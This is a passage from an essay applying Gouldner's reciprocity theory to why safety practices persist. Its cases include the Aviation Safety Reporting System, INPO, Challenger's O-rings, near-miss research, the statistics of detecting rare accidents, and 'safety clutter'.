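The people who run a practice may have alternatives too. Gouldner used the term "functional autonomy" for a part's chance of surviving separation from the larger system. As Andrew reports, a part can "spread its risks" by meeting its needs from several systems. A safety office that draws money from a factory, an insurer and a government grant could lose any one of the three and carry on. Having several funders also makes it harder to tell which of the office's benefits is keeping it open.

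Blau (1964), in *Exchange and Power in Social Life*, argues that someone who regularly supplies a service others need gains power over them unless they can offer the supplier something valuable in return, get the service elsewhere, take it by force, or learn to do without it. If they can do none of these, they have to comply with the supplier's wishes. Blau measures their dependence by how much better the service is than their next-best option.

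Miners who want regular inspections of a mine's roof might offer to work harder in exchange, move to another mine, form a union and strike, or accept the risk. If they can do none of the first three, the manager can cancel the inspections and lose little. The miners still need a safe roof as much as before, but their need alone gives the manager nothing in return for the inspections.

Blau's list also implies that safety staff inside a company have little power of their own unless somebody else, such as an insurer, makes managers need them. A production manager can usually do without the safety team for months or years, until something goes wrong, whereas losing the maintenance team causes a problem within hours.

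### Survivals and unequal exchange

Early anthropologists called a custom a "survival" when nobody could explain it by its present usefulness, and they explained it instead by arrangements that no longer existed. Functionalists disliked the idea. Merton accepted that survivals might exist, but thought sociologists studying literate societies could neglect them because they taught us little about other behaviour. Gouldner objected that anyone who explains why practices persist by their current consequences must also explain practices that have none, or admit that they can't.

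Gouldner's solution was to treat reciprocity as a matter of degree, ranging from exchanges of equal value to cases where one side takes and gives nothing. He thinks both extremes are rare and most exchanges fall somewhere in between. A survival, a practice that people sustain although it gives them nothing back, is then the extreme case of unequal exchange.

A pure survival in safety work might be a form on which nurses record daily checks of a machine the ward no longer owns. A more ordinary case would be a form that takes nurses 500 hours a year and catches one minor error. This form returns some benefit, but so little that it hardly explains why the form persists.

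Early functionalists assumed that any custom that seemed to have outlived its purpose must still make some hidden contribution, and they went looking for it. The anthropologist Audrey Richards complained that this led to far-fetched explanations. People who defend a seemingly useless safety form can reason the same way when they claim that it "builds a safety culture". That claim may be true, but it needs its own evidence.

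If the return is small or missing, power may hold the exchange together. So may the compensating arrangements Gouldner describes, which control the strains of an unequal exchange. Some are ideals of unconditional generosity, such as the Christian advice to turn the other cheek or the feudal idea that nobility brings obligations. Others discourage people from working out who got what, like the cliché that it is the thought that counts. Andrew lists another arrangement, from the 1959 essay, in which both sides share some third structure.

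All of these have counterparts in safety. Medical ethics requires a nurse to protect patients whoever they are. The saying that nobody can put a price on a life discourages managers from asking what a practice achieves for its cost. And a parent company may pay for both a factory and the office that inspects it, so that neither has to satisfy the other.

Gouldner calls the opposite mistake, assuming that people who receive a benefit will always be grateful and repay it, the "Pollyanna Fallacy". Much of the business case for safety relies on this assumption. Someone who argues that safe airlines last because passengers reward them has to show that passengers know which airlines are safer and choose those airlines for that reason.

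Andrew's main objection is that compensating arrangements make the theory almost impossible to refute. Gouldner claims that a practice is less likely to persist without reciprocity "unless compensatory mechanisms are present." When a practice has lasted, a researcher who finds no return can therefore look for a compensating arrangement, and one who finds neither can suppose that the search was not thorough enough. Andrew concludes that the principle comes close to a tautology and has little predictive value.

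This is a serious objection to the general principle, but it weakens particular claims less. Saying that a form persists "because of reciprocity or something that replaces it" explains nothing, whereas saying that it persists because the insurer gives a discount for it, or because the head nurse thinks it is her duty, could turn out to be false. The researcher has to name the supporting arrangement before checking whether the practice lasted, and predict what will happen if that arrangement ends.

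### The exchange and the moral norm

The abstract of Gouldner's 1960 paper distinguishes three meanings of "reciprocity": the actual pattern of mutually contingent exchange, the popular belief that people generally repay one another, and the moral norm that they should. At minimum, the norm requires people to help those who have helped them and not to injure them. Gouldner suspected that every society has some version of it. Lodewijkx, in *Reciprocity, Norm of*, adds that the norm permits penalties for people who fail to reciprocate.

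Reciprocal exchange can exist without a norm of reciprocity. An insurer that lowers a factory's premium after a good inspection may feel no gratitude. Blau gives the example of a neighbour who lends his tools and gets no favours in return. He will hesitate to lend them again, become less friendly, stop trusting the borrower and complain to other neighbours. Self-interest alone would therefore lead most borrowers to return the favour. A shared norm adds moral disapproval, and guilt if the borrower believes in the norm.

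The norm can also exist without the pattern. A patient may be grateful for a safe operation but have no way to repay the people who ran the checklist.

Gouldner observes that a recipient's debt of gratitude depends not only on the size of the benefit but also on how badly the recipient needed help, the giver's resources and apparent motives, and whether the giver was free to refuse. A factory that installs machine guards on its own initiative may therefore earn loyalty from its workers that it might not earn by installing the same guards on an inspector's orders. Gouldner also warns that people come to take a continued service for granted and give less for it over time, so the twentieth year of safe machines may bring the owner less goodwill than the first.

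Gouldner also distinguishes reciprocity from complementarity, in which one person's right is another's duty. If patients have a right to safe care and hospitals have a duty to provide it, patients don't have to give the hospital anything in return. In a reciprocal exchange, each side has both rights and duties. He argues that complementary rights and duties are under constant strain, because people tend to care more about their own rights than about other people's. A right to safety therefore needs further support, such as a court that enforces it.

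Blau's distinction between economic and social exchange affects how we can find out whether a return is contingent. In an economic exchange, the parties specify the terms in advance, so we can read them, as when an insurance policy states the discount for installing sprinklers. In a social exchange, one person does another a favour and expects some return, but nobody specifies what it will be or can bargain over it. A worker whose employer has treated her well may report a hazard, stay late or do neither, and we can only infer her terms from what she does.

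### Who benefits, who pays and what comes back

The table applies Gouldner's conditions to the groups that safety practices most often benefit. It describes typical arrangements, and particular industries will differ.

| Beneficiary | Who usually pays | What the beneficiary may return | Is the return contingent on the benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | The employer, plus the workers' own time | Labour, loyalty, reports of hazards | Partly, if workers notice the danger and have other jobs to go to |
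| Patients | The hospital and its staff | Fees, often through an insurer; trust; choice of hospital | Weakly, since few patients can judge a hospital's safety and emergency patients cannot choose |
| Customers | The manufacturer or operator | Purchases, willingness to pay more | Only where customers can compare safety before buying |
| The public | The operator of the hazard | Votes, complaints, tolerance of the activity | Rarely, and mostly after an accident |
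| Insurers | The insured organisation | Lower premiums, continued cover | Often, if claims or inspections affect the price |
| Regulators | The regulated organisation or person | Licences, lighter enforcement, waived penalties | Usually on compliance, which may not match safety |

Insurers and regulators can make what they give back depend on a practice far more easily than patients or neighbours can, although patients and neighbours are the ones who get hurt. The strangers whom an AI developer's tests protect belong in the public's row. A practice that depends on insurers or regulators will tend to follow what those organisations measure or pay for. An insurer that covers fire damage but not injuries has a financial reason to reward sprinklers but not machine guards. If its discount sustains a factory's inspections, the inspectors may in time check the sprinklers more carefully than the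 guards.

### Beneficiaries who never find out

A patient who never learns that a pharmacist caught a wrong dose cannot give anything back for it, so Gouldner's first condition seems to fail completely.

Research on generalised exchange, in which people help others who don't repay them directly, offers one way round this. *Roots of reciprocity* (Simpson, Harrell and colleagues, 2017) describes two processes that can sustain such exchange. In generalised reciprocity, someone who receives help passes it on to a third person. In indirect reciprocity, someone who gives help receives it from a third person. Generalised reciprocity is no use to the pharmacist, since the patient feels no gratitude to pass on. Indirect reciprocity could work if someone other than the patient sees what the pharmacist did, or at least the results.

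That observer is often an organisation with records of many cases. No patient can tell whether a review prevented an error, but an insurer that covers 200 hospitals can see whether those with reviews file fewer claims. If they do, it can pay those hospitals more, so that protecting patients also benefits the hospital. A union can do the same for workers by comparing injury records across factories. However, these representatives respond only to harm that appears in their records. If wrong doses cause suffering but few claims, the insurer will pay the hospital almost nothing for preventing them.

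Alternatively, people may protect strangers without expecting anything back. In *Why Giving without Receiving?*, an essay that appeared in French in 2008, long after his death, Gouldner argues that every moral code needs a norm of beneficence as well as one of reciprocity. Beneficence requires people to help others according to their needs, whatever those others have done or could do for them. He had already noted in 1960 that the norm of reciprocity leads people to favour those who can repay and neglect those who can't, and that it cannot apply fully to children, the old or the disabled.

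Beneficence probably explains much safety work. A nurse who double-checks an unconscious patient's dose is unlikely to be thinking about claims. But like the director who believes in reviews on principle, she might perform a useless check just as faithfully, unless she and her colleagues find out which checks catch errors and drop the rest.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is an unusually explicit exchange. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wants to hear about mistakes that did not end in accidents. The people who made the mistakes know most about them, but they have reason to keep quiet because the FAA can fine them or suspend their licences. When the FAA began collecting such reports itself in 1975, many pilots distrusted it, and NASA took over as an intermediary the following year.

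The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) invites pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers and anyone else to report hazards to NASA. A federal regulation bars the FAA from using these reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents or crimes. Reporters can also have the penalty waived if the FAA learns of their mistake in another way. According to NASA, this waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and does not fall under the section of aviation law on fitness to hold a licence, and if the FAA has not found the reporter guilty of another violation in the past five years. The reporter must also file within ten days.

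Gouldner thought reciprocity can help start a relationship as well as maintain one. Two suspicious parties may each wait for the other to go first, as at a disarmament conference, unless each trusts the other to repay. Here the government went first by promising protection before it had seen any reports. It put the promise in writing, so pilots did not have to rely on its gratitude.

The protection depends on filing a report, not on how much the report improves safety. A pilot who describes a confusing taxiway that hundreds of others have already described can get the same waiver as one who reveals an unknown fault in an autopilot. It is up to NASA's analysts to get some benefit from the reports.

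It is less clear how far reporting depends on the waiver. According to NASA's *CALLBACK*, the ASRS newsletter, the system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million. These totals do not separate reports by pilots who fear a penalty from reports by mechanics who want a hazard fixed. The waiver does not help a person whose mistake the FAA would never have discovered, and some reports presumably come from such people. The early distrust of the FAA suggests that confidentiality matters a great deal, but confidentiality is separate from the waiver.

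Reporters do not pay the staff of ASRS, so we also need to ask who keeps it going. A federal review in 2025 gave some indication. US law requires agencies to review most data-collecting programmes at least every three years, and NASA invited public comments until 7 July. AVweb's *Comments Sought On Blame-Free Aviation Incident Reporting* mentioned concern that the system could end if too few people supported it, though earlier reviews had not ended it. Wiles (2025), in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article for the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, quoted an assurance that the review was routine but presented it as a chance for pilots to keep the programme strong.

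Such comments are a return in Gouldner's sense, because people who benefit from ASRS help to defend it. But pilots benefit from both safer skies and protection against penalties. They might defend the system just as vigorously if NASA ignored every report, as long as the waiver remained. Passengers gain only the safety, and most have never heard of ASRS. The regulation that protects people who file reports also remains in force whether or not anyone comments, and a routine review is a weak threat to it. The long life of ASRS is good evidence that a bargain between pilots and government can last for half a century, but much weaker evidence that the bargain lasts because it prevents accidents.

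### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. INPO inspects each nuclear plant roughly every two years, using teams that include staff from other companies' plants, and gives the plant a confidential rating.

Joseph Rees explains the companies' motive in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard study of INPO. After Three Mile Island, executives believed that another serious accident anywhere could end the whole industry. Each company's future therefore depended on how safely the least careful company ran its reactors. The companies are also tied together by law. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damages from an accident exceed the plant's own liability insurance, the owners of all the other large reactors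 have to contribute.

In Gouldner's terms, these companies both give and receive benefits. Each one opens its plant to inspectors and lends some of its staff. In return, it learns from other plants' mistakes and gets some assurance that its peers will not ruin it. It also has no good alternative, since running its own reactors well would not protect it from the consequences of a rival's meltdown.

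A company could still save money by cutting corners while benefiting from everyone else's care, but insurance premiums and peer pressure make this less attractive. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the companies own jointly, takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums. Rees also describes meetings at which INPO's president showed each plant's rating to the companies' chief executives, so those with bad ratings had to see them presented in front of their peers.

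The insurance premium is the clearest contingent return, since a better INPO rating can lower it. But the rating is INPO's judgement of a plant, so the premium reflects safety only as well as that judgement does. The discount is also small compared with the cost of a long shutdown, so it is unlikely to have kept INPO going on its own.

Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows that peer pressure mattered but was not enough by itself. INPO criticised the plant's management for years, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticisms to the company's board, and the two top executives soon left. Rees argues that INPO draws much of its influence from the NRC's presence in the background.

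There are therefore at least three explanations of INPO's persistence. Companies may support it because it makes reactors safer, because it keeps the regulator from interfering more, or because leaving would cost them insurance and standing. These explanations are hard to tell apart while INPO, the NRC and the insurer all remain in place. People who live near the plants give little in return. INPO keeps its ratings confidential, so residents cannot use them to reward a good plant or protest against a bad one.

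### Safety as a return for good treatment

ASRS and INPO have written terms. Within a workplace, the exchange is usually closer to the kind Blau described, in which a manager treats people well and they repay it in some unspecified way.

Hofmann and Morgeson (1999), in *Safety-Related Behavior as a Social Exchange*, applied this idea to accidents. They studied 49 group leaders at a manufacturing company and the leaders' supervisors. They measured the leaders' perceived organisational support, meaning how far they felt that the organisation valued them and cared about their well-being, and the quality of their relationships with their supervisors. Leaders who felt supported were more willing to raise safety concerns. Leaders who had better relationships with their supervisors also raised concerns more readily, were more committed to safety and had fewer accidents.

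This result is what we would expect if people repay good treatment by working safely, but it has other possible explanations. A competent supervisor may both get on well with people and run a safe department, or accidents may damage a relationship that used to be good. The sample is also small, with 49 pairs from a single company. The study compares different people, whereas contingency in Gouldner's sense concerns what the same people would do if the good treatment stopped.

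In Blau's theory the debt is unspecified, so workers need not repay it in safety. A grateful worker might instead skip a slow safety check to help the boss meet a deadline. Hofmann, Morgeson and Gerras (2003) addressed this problem in a study of US Army transport teams. Soldiers who had good relationships with their leaders were more likely to see extra safety work as part of their job, but only in teams where safety was clearly a priority. Soldiers apparently repaid their leaders in whatever form the leaders seemed to value, so workers whose boss values only speed may repay the boss by working faster rather than more safely.

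A much larger body of data supports the link between good treatment and safety but does not settle why it exists. In *Safety at Work*, Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann (2011) combined 203 samples covering more than 186,000 people. Of the job resources they examined, a supportive environment most consistently explained safety outcomes across industries. Their explanation relies on engagement and burnout rather than repayment. Support went with more engagement and less burnout, and people who were engaged and not burnt out worked more safely. On this reading, a tired worker misses a hazard because of her tiredness rather than a feeling that the company owes her something.

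Even if workers do repay good treatment with safe work, that would be only half of the exchange Gouldner described. For the exchange to sustain a particular safety practice, managers would also have to notice what workers give back and keep the practice going because of it. These studies measure attitudes, behaviour and accidents, but they do not follow practices such as weekly inspections or hazard meetings over the years to see whether they lasted longer where workers gave more in return.

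## Why the benefits of safety work are hard to notice

A safety practice can persist because of its benefits even if the people it protects give the organisation nothing in return. The organisation might learn from its own results and keep what works, or organisations with the practice might outlast those without it. In both cases, the practice has to make a noticeable difference, and serious accidents are usually too rare for it to do so.

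### Learning and selection

Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, describe organisations as collections of routines, meaning the rules, procedures and conventions people work by. Organisations use a routine more when people associate it with meeting a target and less when they associate it with missing one. They may also search for alternatives and adopt a better one. Routines stay in use after the people who devised them leave, so a new nurse can learn to count sponges without hearing about the patient who prompted the rule.

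Selection does not require anyone to learn. In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that organisations have difficulty changing their basic structure, so a population of organisations changes largely because some close and others open. A safety practice could become more common in this way if airlines without it went out of business more often. Unlike Pettit's virtual selection, this process requires some airlines to actually fail.

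Selection also acts on whole organisations. An airline that survives because it bought fuel cheaply keeps its safety reviews, whether or not they did any good.

### How long a rare accident takes to show up

Suppose a practice halves an organisation's yearly chance of a serious accident, from 1% to 0.5%. Without the practice, the chance of ten years with no serious accident is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. With it, the chance is 0.995¹⁰, or about 95%. A decade with no serious accident is therefore nearly as likely either way.

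Comparing an organisation that has the practice with one that doesn't does little to reveal the benefit. In about 86% of pairs, neither organisation has an accident in ten years. When only one has an accident, it is the one with the practice about a third of the time.

To tell the two rates apart reliably, we need many more years of experience. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of organisation-years needed in each group:

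n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the yearly chance of an accident without the practice and p₂ is the chance with it. The 1.96 sets a two-sided 5% level, meaning that if the practice made no difference, the comparison would wrongly report one, in either direction, 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.005:

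n = 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.004975) / 0.000025 ≈ 4,700

To detect the benefit, a researcher could follow 100 organisations with the practice and 100 without it for 47 years. In a more realistic study, with 50 in each group for ten years, the group without the practice would have five accidents on average, and the group with it two or three. The group with the practice would have nearly a one in four chance of having at least as many accidents as the other. Even if the practice prevented nine accidents in ten, a study would need roughly 1,000 organisation-years in each group.

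If the practice halves something that happens once a week on average, such as a wrong dose on a hospital ward, the comparison takes about 47 weeks with the practice and 47 without. The formula is similar, but it uses average rates instead of yearly chances because these events can recur within a year. The comparison needs the same number of events as in the previous case, about 47 without the practice and 23 with it, but weekly events accumulate faster.

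| How often the event happens without the practice | Organisation-years needed in each group to detect a halving |
|---|---|
| Once a week | 0.9 |
| Once a month | 4 |
| Once a year | 47 |
| Once in ten years | 470 |
| Once in a hundred years | 4,700 |

If a ward gave a wrong dose once a week on average and a practice stopped these errors altogether, the ward's manager could notice the change with little need for statistics. Without the practice, four weeks with no wrong dose would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

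These figures are optimistic because they assume that accidents occur independently, that the rates stay constant throughout the study, and that the two groups are otherwise alike. Organisations can shorten the wait by pooling their records, as airlines do, but Levitt and March warn that people overestimate the experience behind shared advice when its sources are not independent. For example, if ten hospitals recommend a checklist that they all adopted because of the same trial, their recommendations rest on the evidence of that one trial.

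Selection is just as slow. Suppose 1,000 organisations have the practice and 1,000 don't, and any serious accident closes the organisation where it happens, which is harsher than real life. After ten years, about 951 of the first group and 904 of the second are left, so the share with the practice has risen from 50% to 51.3%. It would take almost 140 years for organisations with the practice to outnumber the others two to one. The practice's cost would cancel the whole advantage if it raised the yearly chance of bankruptcy by half a percentage point. In nuclear power, selection between companies may not work at all because, if INPO's founders were right, a meltdown at a careless company could close the careful ones too.

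### Learning the wrong lesson

People draw lessons from experience even when they have too little of it. Levitt and March use the term "superstitious learning" for cases where people feel strongly that they have learned something but are wrong about how their actions were connected to what happened. This can happen in an organisation that nearly always succeeds, because people credit the success to whatever the organisation was doing. It then becomes committed to routines it chose early and more or less arbitrarily.

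Suppose two chemical plants have the accident rates above. One holds a weekly hazard meeting, and the other has just cancelled its meeting to save time. Ten years later, neither has had a serious accident, which was the most likely outcome for both. Managers at the first plant think the meeting has kept them safe, and managers at the second think they were right to cancel theirs. Both groups drew their conclusions from their results, but the results would probably have been the same if each plant had done the opposite.

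A practice can therefore persist through learning but not because of its benefit. The functional argument requires someone to respond to the benefit, but the first plant's managers respond to a clean record, which they would most likely have had without the practice.

An accident may not correct the mistake. According to Levitt and March, supporters of a policy tend to think it failed because people did not pursue it vigorously enough, while opponents think the policy was bad. If the first plant had an explosion, some managers would want two meetings a week and others would want none. A serious accident also raises questions of blame and legal liability, which give people reasons to prefer one explanation over another.

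Targets can hide a benefit too. Levitt and March note that organisations often base their targets on past performance. When the hospital's medication review cuts errors from 40 a month to 25, the director may well make 25 the new target. A month with 25 errors then looks ordinary, even though there might have been 40 without the review.

### No credit for prevention

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001), a well-known paper on this problem, got its title from an engineer at a car company. It draws on more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve how they worked. Most of the practices in these studies were meant to raise output or quality, but maintenance, one of the main examples, also prevents accidents.

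Repenning and Sterman treat a process's performance as the product of its capability and the time people spend working. Capability builds up slowly when people maintain and improve the process, and decays slowly when they stop. A supervisor who skips maintenance therefore gets a "grace period" in which output rises because the machines are running and have not yet begun to break down. Once the machines break down, everyone is busy with repairs and has even less time for maintenance. They call this spiral the capability trap.

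Managers in the trap often misjudge why output rose. In one of the paper's examples, a manager needs six more hours of productive work a week from each employee and pressures them to deliver it. Each employee finds two hours by cutting breaks and four by cutting training and improvement work. The manager sees output rise by six hours' worth, can't see where the hours came from, and concludes that the staff had been slacking. The manager therefore thinks the pressure produced three times as much extra effort as it did. Companies then promote the people who rescue late projects and broken production lines. Someone whose machine never breaks down has no chance to do this, and the people promoted tend to favour others like themselves.

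At the chemical company Du Pont, a team used this theory to build a simulation of a plant that was played like a board game. Within a few hours, players who kept cutting maintenance saved money for a while and then saw the plant decline. At plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, the average time between pump failures rose by 12% with each doubling of operating experience, and maintenance costs fell by 20% on average. At 23 comparable plants without the programme, the time between failures rose by only 5% per doubling, and maintenance costs rose by 7%.

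Nobody assigned plants to the programme at random, so the plants that adopted it may already have had better managers. The results also concern pumps, which fail often. A BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, that used the same simulation had more than 640 pump failures in 1991 and 131 in 1998. When failures are this frequent, a manager can see the change within a year or two.

Even visible success did not protect the programme at Du Pont. A member of the team predicted that once problems declined, the company would take people away and the problems would return. Corporate cost-cutting then reduced staff across the company, and Repenning and Sterman report that this limited the team's ability to expand the programme. The programme's benefit was large, measured and fairly well known inside the company, but the people who ordered the cuts were not responding to it.

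### Near misses

*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) defines near misses as events in which chance helped to avert a failure. They happen more often than accidents, so they ought to make learning easier, but Dillon and Tinsley suspected that people count them as successes.

In their first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the one who failed. The NASA participants' expertise did not remove the effect.

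In a second set of studies, people who knew about an earlier near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. Those who knew felt safer, but they did not necessarily lower their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley had considered whether they were revising the odds, which could be reasonable, since surviving a hazard is some evidence that it is less dangerous than it looked.

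The way people describe a near miss also affects how many precautions are taken afterwards. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012), which used settings including a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm, distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which people see as disasters that did not happen, from "vulnerable" ones, which people see as disasters that almost happened. According to AIHA's summary of the research, *Interpreting Near Misses*, resilient near misses lead people to take substantially fewer precautions. After vulnerable ones, people take about as many as those who have heard of no near miss. Circulating a near-miss report to frighten colleagues into taking more care may therefore have no effect, or make them less careful.

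*On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near-misses* reports a similar result from two wheel-of-fortune experiments, with 51 and 104 participants. Players who narrowly missed a large penalty rated themselves luckier, although they had neither won nor lost anything.

Most of this evidence comes from people imagining a hazard or playing a game, and real hurricanes are a tougher test. In *Close encounters*, Dillon describes a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of people in South Carolina. Hurricane Bertha missed the state in 1996, and Hurricane Fran approached later that year. Dow and Cutter looked for a "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore the second warning because the first came to nothing, and did not find one. So the experiments are stronger evidence that near misses can make people complacent than that they usually do. The hurricane result may not apply to managers, though,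 because officials tell people to leave when a hurricane approaches, whereas a manager who has just had a near miss may get no such instruction.

### O-ring damage before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets that two rubber O-rings were meant to seal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying NASA's records of the O-rings and published her account as *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

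Engineers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings, but they first found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed it, ran tests, and concluded that the joint would still seal with considerably worse damage and that the second ring would hold if the first failed. NASA accepted the risk and flew again. When more damage appeared on later flights, engineers compared it with the damage they had already accepted and judged it tolerable too. Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to treat a departure from what they originally expected as normal because nothing terrible follows.

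She argues that engineers and managers mostly followed NASA's rules, and that pressure to launch had become an ordinary part of how they judged risk. She rejects the common explanation that managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to a schedule. There were also reassuring signs among the warnings, since many flights returned with undamaged rings.

In this history, the safety practices continued but lost some of their power to constrain decisions. NASA kept inspecting the boosters after flights and holding reviews before launches, but each review that accepted some damage made it harder for the next to treat similar damage as a reason to stop. The night before the last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather because cold could stiffen the rings. NASA managers challenged their data, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers.

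Twenty-four shuttle flights had returned safely by then. Even if each flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been about 38%. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring a third of its radius deep, and a test had shown that the ring failed only when cut a full radius deep. NASA called this a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, objected that the design had never allowed for any erosion, so erosion was a sign that something was wrong, not a measure of safety.

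### Faster feedback

Safety managers do not have to wait for disasters to judge whether their work helps. They can track leading indicators, which are measures that tend to change before accidents do, such as the number of overdue repairs or near misses. They can also simulate failures.

Counting near misses instead of serious accidents can make a practice's benefit easier to detect. Suppose an organisation without the practice averages one near miss a year and one serious accident every 100 years, and the practice halves both rates. Detecting the difference takes 47 organisation-years in each group when counting near misses, instead of 4,700 when counting serious accidents. But this reduction depends on the ratio of near misses to serious accidents staying the same. If the practice prevents only mild near misses that would never have become accidents, the number of near misses can halve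 while the risk of a serious accident stays the same.

The O-rings show how informative a good indicator can be. The commission compared all 24 earlier flights and found ring damage on three of the 20 flights with warmer joints and on all four with colder joints. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four colder flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. The commission chose that comparison after the accident, so this figure overstates the evidence, but 24 flights were enough to point to cold as a danger before any shuttle had been lost. The discussion before the launch had centred on flights with damage and left out those without it, which hid most of the pattern.

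Near-miss counts also depend on how much attention people pay. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that NASA was more likely to recognise near misses, instead of treating them as successes, when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of a project. The researchers used records of in-flight anomalies on unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010, according to Design World. A rising count may therefore mean that missions are getting more dangerous or that people are paying more attention. A new safety practice that encourages reporting could look harmful in its first year because people notice and report more near misses.

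Some indicators measure a different harm from the one a practice is meant to prevent. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. The Baker panel, which reviewed BP's American refineries afterwards, concluded in 2007 that the company had mistaken falling rates of personal injury for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. Gloves and handrails prevent cuts and falls, which happen often enough to count, but they don't stop a tower from being overfilled with petrol, as happened at Texas City.

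An indicator of serious accidents is useful only if it shares causes with them and people cannot easily improve the number without addressing those causes. At a refinery, the number of overdue pressure-valve inspections would meet the first condition, because a stuck valve can contribute to an explosion. It would not meet the second if staff could clear the backlog by signing the forms without opening the valves.

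Simulations have a related weakness. Levitt and March describe organisations that supplement their history with hypothetical events. These give people more to learn from and involve less blame, but they can be wrong because someone made them up. Du Pont's designers built the benefits of maintenance into their simulation, so players learned that maintenance was worthwhile. The company could then check this lesson against real pumps, which failed often enough to test it. It could not have checked a simulation of a once-in-a-century explosion this way.

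## Practices that last without helping the people they serve

If nobody can easily tell whether a safety practice works, useful practices may lapse and useless ones may last. Something other than safety benefits must keep the useless ones going, such as a legal or contractual duty, the expense or effort of switching, the interests of whoever delivers the practice, its legitimacy with outsiders, or habit.

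### Safety clutter

In 2018 Drew Rae, a safety researcher at Griffith University in Australia, and his colleagues gave the name "safety clutter" to procedures, documents, roles and activities that people perform in the name of safety but that do not make operational work safer. In a 2023 podcast interview, Safety Labs by Slice's *How to reduce safety clutter*, Rae explains that they pooled observations from projects in which researchers had spent weeks or months at workplaces, rather than running a separate study, and then asked practitioners whether the conclusions matched their experience. This method works well for finding examples of clutter but poorly for estimating how common it is.

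They describe three ways clutter builds up. The first is duplication. At the worst site they found, a subcontractor's worker had to sit through five safety inductions before starting work. The second is generalisation, in which people apply a rule where its hazard is absent. Rae heard of a manager who asked workers to put up a ladder so that he could record that they were following the rule on working at height. The third is over-specification, in which people add steps after each mishap until the procedure no longer fits the job. For example, a driver has to confirm that an electric car's fuel cap is on.

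In *Safety clutter* (2026), Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues tried to define the idea more exactly. They held three day-long discussions with 29 construction safety experts, and one researcher spent about 200 hours with crews on 11 construction sites. They concluded that "clutter" should refer to a wasteful feature of an activity, not to the whole activity. For example, one crew heard about the same heat hazard for the same task in three meetings in one day, when one meeting might have been useful. The study recorded what practitioners consider wasteful but did not measure whether anything reduced accidents. Practitioners can misjudge what is wasteful, because a check that prevents one death in a hundred years would look like clutter to nearly everyone who performs it.

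The evidence is better for the "Take 5", a card on which workers note hazards before they start a task. Dunham's *Failing to check the box* lists five reasons for using the cards: to plan the work, make workers more careful, teach them about hazards, collect data on hazards, and demonstrate due diligence. In *Should We Cut the Cards?*, Havinga, Shire and Rae (2022) observed and interviewed workers at a large construction project during periods when the cards were compulsory, optional or banned. They found no evidence that the cards achieved any of the first four aims. They studied only one project, and looked for changes in how people worked rather than a fall in accidents, which would have been too rare to count.

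Rae had hoped that trials would help companies drop useless practices, but he now says this has not worked. He reports that companies put considerable effort into supporting trials of particular safety activities, learned that the activities were not working as people thought, and are still using them. He does not say how many companies did this or how long they had to act. Still, a company that agrees to a trial is probably more open to evidence than most. Unless managers disbelieved the results, something other than the benefit to workers kept these activities going.

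### Four kinds of explanation

*Path dependence in historical sociology* (Mahoney, 2000) divides explanations of why institutions continue into four kinds. In a utilitarian explanation, people keep an institution because they would lose more than they would gain by changing it. In a functional explanation, the institution continues because it serves some larger system. In a power explanation, it continues because an influential group benefits from it and can defend it even if most other people lose. In a legitimation explanation, it continues because people consider it right or appropriate, whether they actively approve of it or passively accept how things are.

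Compulsion and switching costs are mainly utilitarian explanations, the interests of those who deliver a practice fall under power, and legitimacy with outsiders and habit fall under legitimation. These categories overlap, since a legal duty also involves power, and a company that tries to impress its regulator may be calculating costs. The division is useful because what would end a practice depends on which explanation is right. A practice kept for utilitarian reasons should change when costs and gains shift, one kept by power when the influential group weakens, and one kept by legitimation when people's beliefs change.

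### Legal and contractual compulsion

A practice can last because a regulator or client would penalise the organisation for stopping. The five inductions lasted partly for this reason. The client and the contractor each faced audits, and each had to show that every worker had completed its own induction. Neither could drop its version without risking a penalty, even if everyone agreed that one induction was enough.

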